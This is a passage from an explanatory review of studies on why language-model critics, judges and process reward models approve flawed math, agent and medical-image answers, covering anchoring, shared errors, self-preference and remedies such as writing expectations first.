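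Another experiment has the same ambiguity. Sun and colleagues applied probes at ten points during the chain of thought. For the damaged solutions that gpt-oss-20b approved, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid rose from near 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict. The right answer may have gradually overridden evidence of a flaw, or the probe may have been detecting the verdict as it formed.

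Results broken down by type of flaw are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model's representations are corrupted. In gpt-oss-20b, a probe of the activations identified 84% of the shuffled solutions as invalid, but the model itself rejected only 22.8%. The activations therefore seem to have contained evidence of the disorder in most of the shuffled solutions that the model approved. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model often detects such flaws and then excuses them. The evidence was less clear for solutions with missing steps, where the probe identified 56.9% as invalid and the model rejected 41.1%.

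### Changing the answer inside the model

Probes can show only that activations correlate with a verdict. To test whether the answer influences the verdict, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that a model had approved and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. They ran the model on each altered solution and saved its activations at the answer. They then ran it on the same solution with the right answer, replaced its activations there with the saved ones, and let it write its critique. This technique, causal patching, makes the model process a right answer as if it were the wrong one.

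They patched either all layers at once or only the layer where a probe had been most accurate. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text. The table shows the share of approvals that became rejections.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
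| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

More than half of the approvals flipped even though the reasoning stayed the same, which is good evidence that the answer affects the verdict. It is weaker evidence that the right answer had stopped the models from seeing the flaw, because a critic should reject a solution with a wrong answer anyway, and can do so without noticing anything wrong with the argument.

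In one example, the damaged solution simplified an algebraic expression with a circular argument. After patching, gpt-oss-20b rejected it because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. The quoted objection did not mention the circular argument, but Sun and colleagues still classified the response as strict rejection. In a second example, the patched model labeled the explanation unclear, wrongly marked the answer correct, and approved the solution again.

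Patching a wrong answer into sound solutions would help separate these explanations. If approvals of sound solutions changed to rejections just as often, the same change for damaged solutions would show little beyond the models' ability to reject wrong answers. Sun and colleagues don't report such a control. They describe the right answer as causally necessary for the failure, but between 13% and 50% of the approvals remained when they changed the answer in the text. They also suspect that training focused on final answers produced the bias, but they didn't test this.

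### Process reward models

Process reward models can also approve flawed solutions that reach the right answer, even though they score each step. Sun and colleagues tested several, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which rejected 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions but only 67.8% of the damaged solutions with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. This model writes no critique, so its errors can't come from re-solving the problem in writing.

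Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. A step may look correct by itself even though it doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and a model that scores each step may give too little weight to what came before. Training labels may also be misleading. Developers often score a step by having a language model continue the solution from it several times and measuring the share of continuations that reach the right answer. A strong model can repair a mistake or fill a gap as it continues, so a bad step can get a high score.

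The weakness also appears with errors that nobody planted. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports results on 521 ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. Most of the process reward models identified the wrong step in fewer than half of them. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was trained on labels from continuations, averaged 13.9% across the four parts of the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers kept only the training examples where a language model's judgement agreed with the labels from continuations, averaged 53.9%.

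### Is it a mistake to fill in a missing step?

Some approvals in VAIR are easier to defend than others. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives 25 miles as the distance between the stops, leaving out the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, inferred that the student had done the subtraction, and gave full marks, as a teacher might reasonably do.

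In a separate experiment, Madiraju deleted a required step from each solution and asked four small open models whether the answer followed. The models approved 78% to 99% of these solutions. Madiraju considers an approval defensible when the missing step can be inferred from the rest.

The critics in VAIR had stricter instructions. Their rubric required them to grade the validity of the reasoning and listed "logical leaps" among the significant errors. The six graded examples included shuffled steps and a missing premise, but none showed a missing step. The open models had a shorter, more explicit prompt to reject any solution with a logical gap, even if the final answer was right, but they still approved many damaged solutions.

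The approvals were mistakes under those instructions. But the human participants, who had the same rubric and examples as the nine reasoning models, were close to chance on missing steps. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found a similar weakness when 800 participants each read a model's explanation of a moral judgement. They reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with an omission, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 15.5% of those with no planted error.

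Experts don't apply one standard either. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four mathematicians graded seven student proofs, each out of 10, and their scores differed by at least 3 points on more than half of the proofs. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) found that nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a colleague or a student. In VAIR, the critics were told that they were grading a student's homework, where showing the work is usually part of the task.

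An omission can matter much more in a difficult proof. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) examined 17 cases in which a model that checked solutions for completeness disagreed with GPT-5.4. In ten of them, the checker wrongly accepted a solution that omitted an important step. Most of these solutions took an approach that could plausibly have worked if completed. A critic that silently fills in the missing step may hide the point where the argument would fail.

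Missing steps account for 23% of VAIR, and all nine models did poorly on them. Approving a solution that skips an obvious subtraction is a less clear failure than approving a circular argument or an unsupported premise, so the overall error rates probably overstate how often the strongest models accept unsound reasoning.

### Wrong numbers in the middle of a solution

A critic has less excuse for approving a wrong number than for approving an omission. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested critics on 720 solutions with correct final answers and several altered copies of each. One copy had one wrong number in the middle but kept the correct final answer. Another had only a wrong final answer. A third had the same wrong answer everywhere the correct one had appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support it. The table gives the share of each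 version that three reasoning models approved.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any of the critics. A wrong final answer had a large effect on DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, which fits answer confirmation bias. R1-distill, the smallest of the three, approved most solutions even when the final answer was wrong.

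Qwen3.6 must have done more than solve each problem itself and compare answers, because then it would have treated both kinds of wrong-answer solution alike. It approved 54% of solutions when the wrong answer appeared throughout and 34% when it appeared only at the end. It evidently favored solutions whose reasoning agreed with their answer, even when both were wrong.

Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps depended on each altered number, so some of the errors may not have mattered. The solutions were also long chains of thought, in which one wrong digit is easy to miss. Their length may explain an apparent conflict with *C2-Faith* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was better at catching altered steps when they contained concrete mathematical expressions. The steps it wrongly accepted were more likely to contain procedural words such as "let" and "substitute",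 and in critiquing them it tended to write only that the step "directly follows".

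## Does seeing the solution cause the echo?

A critic reads a solution before judging it, and this may bias the critic toward agreement, an effect called anchoring. If anchoring causes echoing, a simple remedy is to withhold the solution until the critic has worked out what a correct one should look like.

### The case for anchoring

A critic predicts each word from an input that already contains a complete and confident solution, and the critique usually begins by restating part of that solution. The most likely continuation of a fluent argument and a faithful summary is text that agrees with both. Each "correct" the critic writes becomes part of the input and makes another "correct" more likely at the next step.

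In the earlier example of the shop's 20% discount, the solution wrongly takes off 20, and that number is already in the critic's input when it starts to calculate. A critic that had seen only the problem might have worked out the correct 24. In its strongest form, the anchoring explanation also explains why critics retrace a solution's method, and why re-solving a problem can fail when the critic can see the solution.

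Disagreement is also a plausible continuation, though, because the input contains the errors and an instruction to look for them. A critic has to see a step to test it, so the remedy can only delay when the critic sees the solution.

Experiments on anchoring have changed different things, and they are easy to confuse:

| Change | What the critic no longer sees | What it still sees |
|---|---|---|
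| New session | The conversation that produced the solution | The whole solution |
| Hidden author | Who wrote the solution | The whole solution |
| Hidden solution | The solution, while the critic works out what to expect | The problem |

Only hiding the solution tests whether its text anchors the critic. A new session leaves every word of it in place.

### A judge misled by the answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had language models grade chatbots' answers and noticed that GPT-4 misgraded answers to some elementary math questions that it could solve when asked separately. They concluded that the answers it was grading had misled it.

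They then tried three prompts on ten math questions, each with answers from two weak models. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, which made 20 judgements per prompt. When it graded immediately, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, with the answers still in view, it made this mistake in 6. When it solved the problem in a separate call and then graded with its own answer as a reference, it made the mistake in 3.

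Most of the improvement came from making the judge solve the problem at all. Hiding the answers accounts for only the drop from 6 to 3, which could easily be chance with ten questions. The transcripts are more suggestive, because Zheng, Chiang and colleagues report that when GPT-4 solved a problem with the answers in view, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was about to grade.

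The wording of a solution may also influence a judge. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested eight models as judges of math answers and could predict 70% of their decisions from simple linguistic features, such as sequences of parts of speech. The judges also tended to choose the better model's answer even when that answer was wrong. But better models probably write differently from weaker ones and are also right more often, so even the decisions of a judge that looked only at the math would partly correlate with wording.

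### Writing down expectations first

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, ran a much larger test, though not on math. Their critics judged AI agents carrying out tasks in a web browser or on a desktop computer. The critic received the task and a record of the agent's screenshots and actions, and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

In one task, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind, but it never compared prices and stopped after putting an item in the cart. The critics approved the attempt and wrote reasoning to justify it. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed attempts "agreement bias". Over about 1,300 attempts, false acceptance rates ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for a small Gemini model.

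Their remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the critic's work in two:

k ~ π( · | q, t₀)

v ~ π( · | q, t, k)

Here q is the task, t₀ is the first screenshot and t is the whole attempt. The critic π writes k, a description of how people usually do such a task, before it sees what the agent did. It then reads the attempt alongside this description and gives the verdict v. In the shopping task, the critic that worked this way detected that the agent had never compared prices.

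False acceptance fell in all 14 configurations tested. It dropped from 60% to 35% for GPT-4.1 Mini, the largest improvement, and from 22% to 13% for GPT-5. The increase in false rejections varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from rejecting 6% of the successful attempts to 12%, while GPT-5 went only from 14% to 15%.

These gains might have come from the description itself, which works as a checklist, rather than from the order of events. Another experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks helps separate these explanations.

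| What the critic does | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the attempt directly | 53% | 10% |
| Writes its expectations with the attempt in view, then judges | 51% | 10% |
| Writes its expectations before seeing the attempt, then judges | 33% | 15% |
| The same, with a prompt made for the first step | 29% | 16% |

Having the critic write down its expectations hardly helped when it could already see the attempt. Andrade and colleagues explain that the critic then tends to describe a way of doing the task that fits what the agent did. An attempt will pass a checklist derived from it. This is the best evidence for anchoring in this group of studies, because the critic had the same kind of checklist in both cases, and it made much difference only when the critic wrote it without seeing the attempt.

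However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the attempt. The model also wrote the blind expectations in a separate call, and a model may write a better description when that is its only task. A version that included the whole attempt in a separate first call would have distinguished the two effects.

### Is the critic just stricter?

Self-grounded verification might only make a critic harder to please. In that case, adjusting the critic's threshold for approval would do as well.

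Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts for each attempt and used 605 attempts with known outcomes to choose what share of favorable verdicts should count as approval. With that threshold, the critic approved 32% of the failed attempts and rejected 23% of the successful ones. With self-grounded verification, which needed no known outcomes, it approved 29% of the failed attempts and rejected 16% of the successful ones, so the method had made the critic better at telling success from failure.

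Some of the critic's false rejections are also debatable. An agent may buy the first product it finds, which happens to be the cheapest. The benchmark's program counts that as a success, but the critic rejects it because the agent didn't compare prices. Rejection is arguably the better verdict here, as it is for a math solution that reaches the right answer by unsound steps.

Other remedies helped little while the critic could still see the attempt. Majority voting didn't help, because a critic that leans toward approval on one reading usually does so on the next. On failed web tasks, a randomly sampled verdict was right only 48% of the time. With a web search tool, the critic's false acceptance rate was 56%, slightly higher than without it.

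The better critic also helped the agents more. On the web tasks, an agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary critic, and 54% with feedback from a critic that had written its expectations first.

The critics in these experiments saw only screenshots and actions, not the agents' explanations, and they still approved failed attempts. This counts against the strongest form of the anchoring explanation, because it shows that agreement bias doesn't require a fluent argument to agree with. The bias also appeared when critic and agent came from different model families, so it can't be only a preference for the critic's own work.

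### Context contamination in proof systems

Several systems for research mathematics use separate components to write proofs and check them. One is the open-source system in *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which writes proofs of open problems and checks them with language models. The paper lists seven ways in which language models fail at such proofs, the first of which is context contamination. According to the paper, a model that writes and checks a proof in the same session remembers its strategy and is "predisposed to accept its own arguments".

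QED therefore runs the prover and the verifier as separate calls. The verifier receives the problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or abandoned attempts. In the terms used above, this is a new session, because the verifier still sees the full proof.

An and colleagues also report that their earliest version already used separate calls to the same model, yet the verifier still often missed subtle flaws. They attribute this to reasoning tendencies that the two calls shared. The account comes from their experience of building the system, not from a controlled comparison, but it goes against the simplest version of their diagnosis, that the shared conversation was the main problem. If it had been, removing it should have fixed most of the failures.

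Later results from QED, however, suggest that a critic can be reliable when it checks the work of the same model. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. By then QED also had a much more elaborate procedure, which checked the problem statement, the citations and the proof's structure before going through the proof line by line.

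The sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would still all be correct about one time in 20. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound. A critic that approves only 8% of candidates can avoid false acceptances partly by being strict.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), similarly has a generator that proposes a solution and a verifier that examines it. Depending on the verdict, the solution becomes the final output, goes to a reviser for small repairs, or is discarded so that the generator can start again. The whole agent runs on a version of Gemini Deep Think, so the verifier has a separate role but the same underlying abilities as the generator.

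*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) gives practical reasons for this design. The verifier finds flaws, its findings guide the next revision, and the agent can report that it has failed to solve a problem, which saves researchers time. None of these benefits depends on anchoring, and the article doesn't compare Aletheia with a version that lacks the verifier. Its remedy for confirmation bias is "balanced prompting", which means asking the model to prove or refute a statement in the same request. This changes what the question presupposes but doesn't hide anything from the model.

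A proposer and verifier with separate roles may also share information. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), in a survey of such systems, describes one called RMA in which the two work through a shared memory. The popularity of separate verifiers is therefore weak evidence that they help by preventing anchoring.

### Starting a new session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model reviews its work better in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean (computer code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and the same model planted five errors in each. It then reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new one that contained only the finished piece. Song reasoned that the conversation that produced the work anchors the reviewer, so that it "does not scrutinize; it rationalizes".

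The F1 score here differs from the one used for ProcessBench. It combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. In the first of three runs, the fresh session scored 37.2% and the original session 25.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session ranked first in all three runs.

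In October 2026 Song withdrew that statement after rechecking the records. The fresh session had ranked first only in the first run. One run of the same-session reviews was also unreliable, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that these findings were a model's unedited output, so he or she dropped the run. The averages were then 28.6% for the fresh session and 27.1% for the original one (p = 0.26). Including the dropped run would have given p = 0.043.

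The corrected result leaves open whether a new session makes a difference. The fresh session's score fell from 37.2% in the first run to 23.7% in the third, and an experiment with that much variation could easily miss a modest effect.

The experiment was also a weak test of anchoring. The model planted the errors in separate sessions, so the production conversation presumably contained no arguments for them, whereas a model that makes a mistake on its own has usually argued for it. Also, reviews from the fresh session were mostly in English and those from the original session in Korean, and the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. Even a clear advantage for the fresh session would have been hard to interpret, because a fresh session also shortens the input, from more than 50,000 tokens to about 5,000 by Song's estimate.

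Only one difference remained significant in the re-analysis. A second review in the original session, with the first review in view, scored 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for the fresh session. Song takes this to mean that a second review should be done in a new session. But the lower score doesn't seem to reflect increasing agreement, because the repeated reviews contained about as many findings as the single ones (5.5 per piece against 5.6). Fewer of those findings matched a planted error.

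### A new session or a new model?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same 30 pieces and added reviewers from other companies. Its results include how much two reviews overlap, measured as the number of planted errors both reviews found divided by the number at least one found.

| Pair of reviews | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of Claude | 52% |
| Fresh session and original session of Claude | 60% |
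| Fresh session of Claude and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Fresh session of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Claude found much the same errors whether or not it could see the conversation that produced the solution. A different model found a somewhat different set. If seeing the conversation had made Claude miss particular errors, a fresh session should have found them, and the errors found with and without the conversation should have overlapped less than those found in two fresh sessions.

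Using two models also increased the number of errors found. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. However, on the pieces where all the reviews ran successfully, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. Song therefore could not tell whether the benefit came from using a different model or a better reviewer. The choice of model clearly mattered, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing alone scored below Claude reviewing its own work.

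### Hiding the author

A critic might also approve a solution because it recognizes the work as its own. Song cites a study by Choi and colleagues (2025) of debates between models, in which removing speaker labels greatly reduced this kind of bias. For one model, the gap between its tendency to adopt another's answer and its tendency to keep its own fell from 0.608 to 0.024. Outside debates, too, models often correct an error presented as someone else's but leave the same error uncorrected in their own output.

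The fresh sessions in Song's experiment also removed this cue, because they didn't indicate that the reviewer had written the piece. Removing both the conversation and the author's identity produced no significant gain over a single review in the original session. Authorship also can't explain why the critics of web agents approved the failures of unrelated models.

### How much anchoring can explain

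On the web tasks, having the critic write its expectations before seeing the attempt, rather than after, reduced false acceptance from 51% to 33%, or to 29% with a better prompt. That eliminated roughly 35% to 43% of the wrong approvals. GPT-5's drop from 22% to 13% is proportionally similar, but its baseline was a critic that wrote no expectations.

The true share could be larger, because the critic still read the whole attempt before giving its verdict and may have been anchored by it. It could also be smaller, if part of the gain came from generating the description in a separate call. The corresponding evidence for math is GPT-4's improvement from 6 failures to 3, which is too little to support any estimate. A math solution, unlike a series of clicks, also includes an argument for its own correctness. That could make anchoring stronger, but these experiments don't measure whether it does.

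Anchoring on the solution therefore seems to be a cause of wrong approvals, probably a substantial one, but not the main cause in every setting. The evidence for anchoring on the earlier conversation is much weaker. A user who pastes the same solution into a new session removes the earlier conversation but keeps the solution, which matters more.

Andrade and colleagues trace many of the remaining failures on the web tasks mainly to the critics' limited ability to interpret images, which is unrelated to the order in which the critics saw things. In one case, both the agent and the critic miscounted the objects in a picture, and hiding the agent's count would not have made the critic better at counting.

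## Would the critic have made the same mistake anyway?

A critic may approve a wrong step because it would have written the same step itself. If it has learned a false rule, it will accept a solution that uses the rule, whether or not the solution's wording influenced it. This is a shared error, a mistake that solver and critic both make because they have the same weaknesses. Hiding the solution from the critic, the natural remedy for anchoring, wouldn't prevent it.

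One question in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the reference answer for judges to grade against. It chose a suitable formula but calculated (−1) × 3 as 3 instead of −3, so the terms cancelled and it gave the area as 0 instead of 3. GPT-4 made this mistake without seeing a wrong solution. A critic that re-solved the problem the same way would approve any solution with the same slip and reject a correct one.

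### Questions the critic can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked 40 of these reference answers and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. They then tested whether models can grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Six models wrote 1,200 answers to questions in math, reasoning, business and finance, and analysts with finance degrees marked the answers. The table shows how well three critics agreed with the analysts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last three columns cover only the questions the critic had answered wrongly.

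| Critic | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong | Same, with its own answer as a reference | Same, with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

All three critics graded much worse on questions they couldn't answer. They did well on those questions once they had a correct reference, so lacking the right answer had hurt them more than any extra difficulty in grading. Their own answers helped little because those answers were wrong.

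This also limits how widely we can apply the earlier finding by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues that GPT-4 graded math better after solving the problems separately. Solving a problem first can help a critic that knows how to solve it, but a critic that doesn't will compare the solution with its own wrong answer.

### Models judging their own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both anchoring and shared error on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or how many lesions are visible. Six small open models that can read images, three of them built for medicine, each answered five sets of questions. Each model then judged, in a new session, whether its own answers were correct.

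The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. The rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The models rejected far fewer of their correct answers, between 16% and 19% on average.

A lenient critic would accept many wrong answers no matter which model wrote them, so Jin and colleagues also had all six models judge one another's wrong answers as well as their own, without telling them who had written each one. Across the 122,364 verdicts, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the critic had produced it, even after they adjusted for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. At these ratios, a critic that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

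The critics might have recognized and favored their own style. As a control, Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favored their own answers in both halves, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. This difference ranged from 26 points for Gemma-4 to −7 points for Phi-4-Multimodal, and it wasn't statistically clear for most individual models.

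Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for one's own output can't fully explain the effect. The result also fits shared error. A critic that re-solves each question and compares answers will favor its own correct answers, since it can usually reproduce them. It will favor its own wrong answers even more strongly, because correct answers are the same across models, while wrong answers often differ.

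Studies of text give a more mixed picture of self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier experiments in which judges had chosen their own wrong or inferior answers over better ones. They replaced each of those answers with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the other models' wrong answers slightly more than its own.

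This suggests that much of the apparent bias toward a model's own answers comes from difficulty with the question. It isn't evidence against shared error, however, because on a multiple-choice question the replacement may well pick the same wrong option as the judge did, and a judge that treats that option as correct will favor it regardless of who wrote it.

### Hiding the answer

To test anchoring, Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing the wrong answer they were supposed to check. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 cases, 8.3% of the new answers were correct, 75.7% repeated the error, and the remaining 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear.

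A critic that re-solved the question without seeing the answer, then approved the answer if it matched its own, accepted about 90% of the wrong answers. This check was worse than asking for a verdict, so seeing the answer evidently helped the models reject some mistakes they would otherwise have repeated.

The settings may partly explain how often the model repeated its answers. In at least one of the experiments, it re-solved each question using the original prompt, with random variation in its output turned off. This setup tends to produce the same answer again even when another answer was almost as likely. More varied attempts might have produced different answers more often, though not necessarily correct ones.

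Another way of hiding the answer worked better. Jin and colleagues adapted self-grounded verification, the method from the web-agent study, by having the critic describe the relevant findings before it saw the answer. This reduced false acceptance from about 73% to 59%. But Phi-4-Multimodal accepted more wrong answers (58%, up from 46%).

Jin and colleagues also examined whether the critics were failing to look at the image. When they replaced each image with a similar one, the critics still gave 66.4% of their wrong approvals and 70.4% of their correct ones. The verdicts therefore depended somewhat on the image, but replacing it removed wrong and correct approvals at similar rates. The similar image may sometimes have shown the same thing. Marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it didn't reliably improve the verdicts.

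A fact that settled the question did help. In a small experiment, Jin and colleagues had a critic judge statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's midpoint, or above or below it. They sometimes supplied one of the region's true coordinates. The critic reached a correct verdict in 57% of attempts when given the coordinate that decided the question, 44% when given the other, irrelevant coordinate, and 48% when given neither. Extra information therefore helped only when it distinguished a right answer from a wrong one.

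Even so, 57% is a poor result when the critic was given the deciding fact. Of the attempts with a readable verdict, about 60% were correct. These small models had trouble both reading the image and drawing the conclusion.

### Turning a disagreement into a test

Jin and colleagues used these findings to build a remedy called MirageCheck. It rechecks only answers the critic has already accepted, such as an answer that a shadow on a chest X-ray is in the left lung. Each step uses the same model in a separate session.

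1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, and says the right lung. With the image hidden, it then turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung contains the shadow.
2. **Measure.** A new session receives the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes.
3. **Bind.** Another session receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without learning which was the original. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. The approval stands only if this is the original answer.

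The rival answer only identifies what to check in the image, and doesn't count against the original. The disagreement between the two answers becomes a discriminating test, provided the model can read the relevant detail correctly.

MirageCheck reduced false acceptance considerably, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Jin and colleagues report an average false acceptance rate of 39.5% when they break the results down by dataset and 44.8% when they break them down by model, even though both averages should cover the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. The improvement over self-grounded verification is therefore either 19 or 15 percentage points.

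The method also made the critics stricter. On average across the datasets, the share of correct answers they rejected rose from about 16% to 38%. Their accuracy, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally, rose from 55.5% to 61.2%, where guessing would give 50%. In a related experiment, the models had answered about 41% of the questions correctly. At that rate, an ordinary approval would raise the chance that an answer is correct to 45%, and an approval that survived MirageCheck would raise it to 52%, which is a real improvement but still too low for a reader to rely on.

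The gain doesn't come only from approving fewer solutions. On one dataset, withdrawing the same number of approvals at random made the critics slightly worse overall. Withdrawing an approval whenever the re-solved answer disagreed reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck reduced it to 40.3%. Removing any of the three steps also made the method worse.

Asking the model more often was not enough either. MirageCheck needed about nine calls to the model per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts. On the cases where every method gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of the wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. A third method, which had the model solve the problem nine more times and approved the original answer if enough of the new ones agreed with it, accepted more than 99%, since voting can't correct a mistake the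 model makes every time.

Wrong approvals also made the models' revised answers worse when used as feedback. Over five rounds of checking and revising, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary critic. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better critic prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

### From images to mathematics

These results may not carry over fully to mathematics. Jin and colleagues point out that solving an equation can take several steps, while checking a proposed solution may require only substitution. Questions about images often have no such shortcut. To check whether a scan shows two lesions or three, the critic has to find and count them, which is the task that went wrong the first time.

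Substituting a number can expose an error that the critic shares with the solver, because it relies on a different skill from the one that failed. In the cosine problem from ProcessBench, a critic that shared the solver's false rule could still refute it by setting θ to 0, which requires only the values of two cosines.

But not every mathematical step can be tested this way. A critic that misapplies a theorem, or overlooks the same missing case as the solver, may have no simple number to substitute. Even when a test is available, the critic may not use it, as the earlier powers-of-2 example showed.

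The medical setting also seems unusually hard. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. The models were also small, so the 71.0% figure is a poor guide to how often a strong critic approves a wrong step in a proof.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* provides evidence from a wider range of tasks. It measures a critic's usefulness by a quantity called verifier gain:

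gain = P(correct | approved) − p

If 70% of the solver's answers are correct, and 76% of the ones the critic approves are correct, the gain is 6 percentage points. Gains were larger for school and competition math, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depended on factual knowledge. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, while checking a fact takes nearly the same knowledge as recalling it. But when a model checked its own answers, the gains were small on every kind of task, including math.

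### A critic from the same family or another one

The study covered 37 open models on nine benchmarks and compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in their family (such as a smaller Qwen3 model), and those of models from other families. On average, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger within the family, and largest across families.

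Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when models compare two answers, with stronger models more often preferring their own wrong answer to another model's correct one. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

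One reason may be that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The mistakes left in a finished solution are then the ones the model's own checks missed, so it is unsurprising that the same model misses them again as a critic.

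The study measured how alike two models are by converting their solutions into lists of numbers that represent meaning and comparing the lists. Critics accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were similar to their own, both within and across model families. This is consistent with critics and solvers making the same mistakes, but similar solutions also tend to share a style. The same correlation would appear if critics were more likely to accept familiar wording.

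### How alike are different models' mistakes?

A critic from another company helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the original model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies.

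Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This "judge" reads no solutions, so they can't anchor it. It still overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is wrong on half of the questions that another model gets wrong, and the two choose the same option on 60% of the questions both get wrong. The judge then accepts 30% of the other model's wrong answers.

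That figure would probably be lower for open-ended math, where two mistaken solvers have far more than three wrong answers to choose from. Multiple-choice questions also tend to include wrong options that mislead people and may mislead models too.

Judges that do read the answers also favor models similar to themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Nine judges then graded free-form answers from 39 models without reference answers. All nine gave higher scores to models with mistakes like their own, even after the analysis controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version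 of the questions (51% versus 41%).

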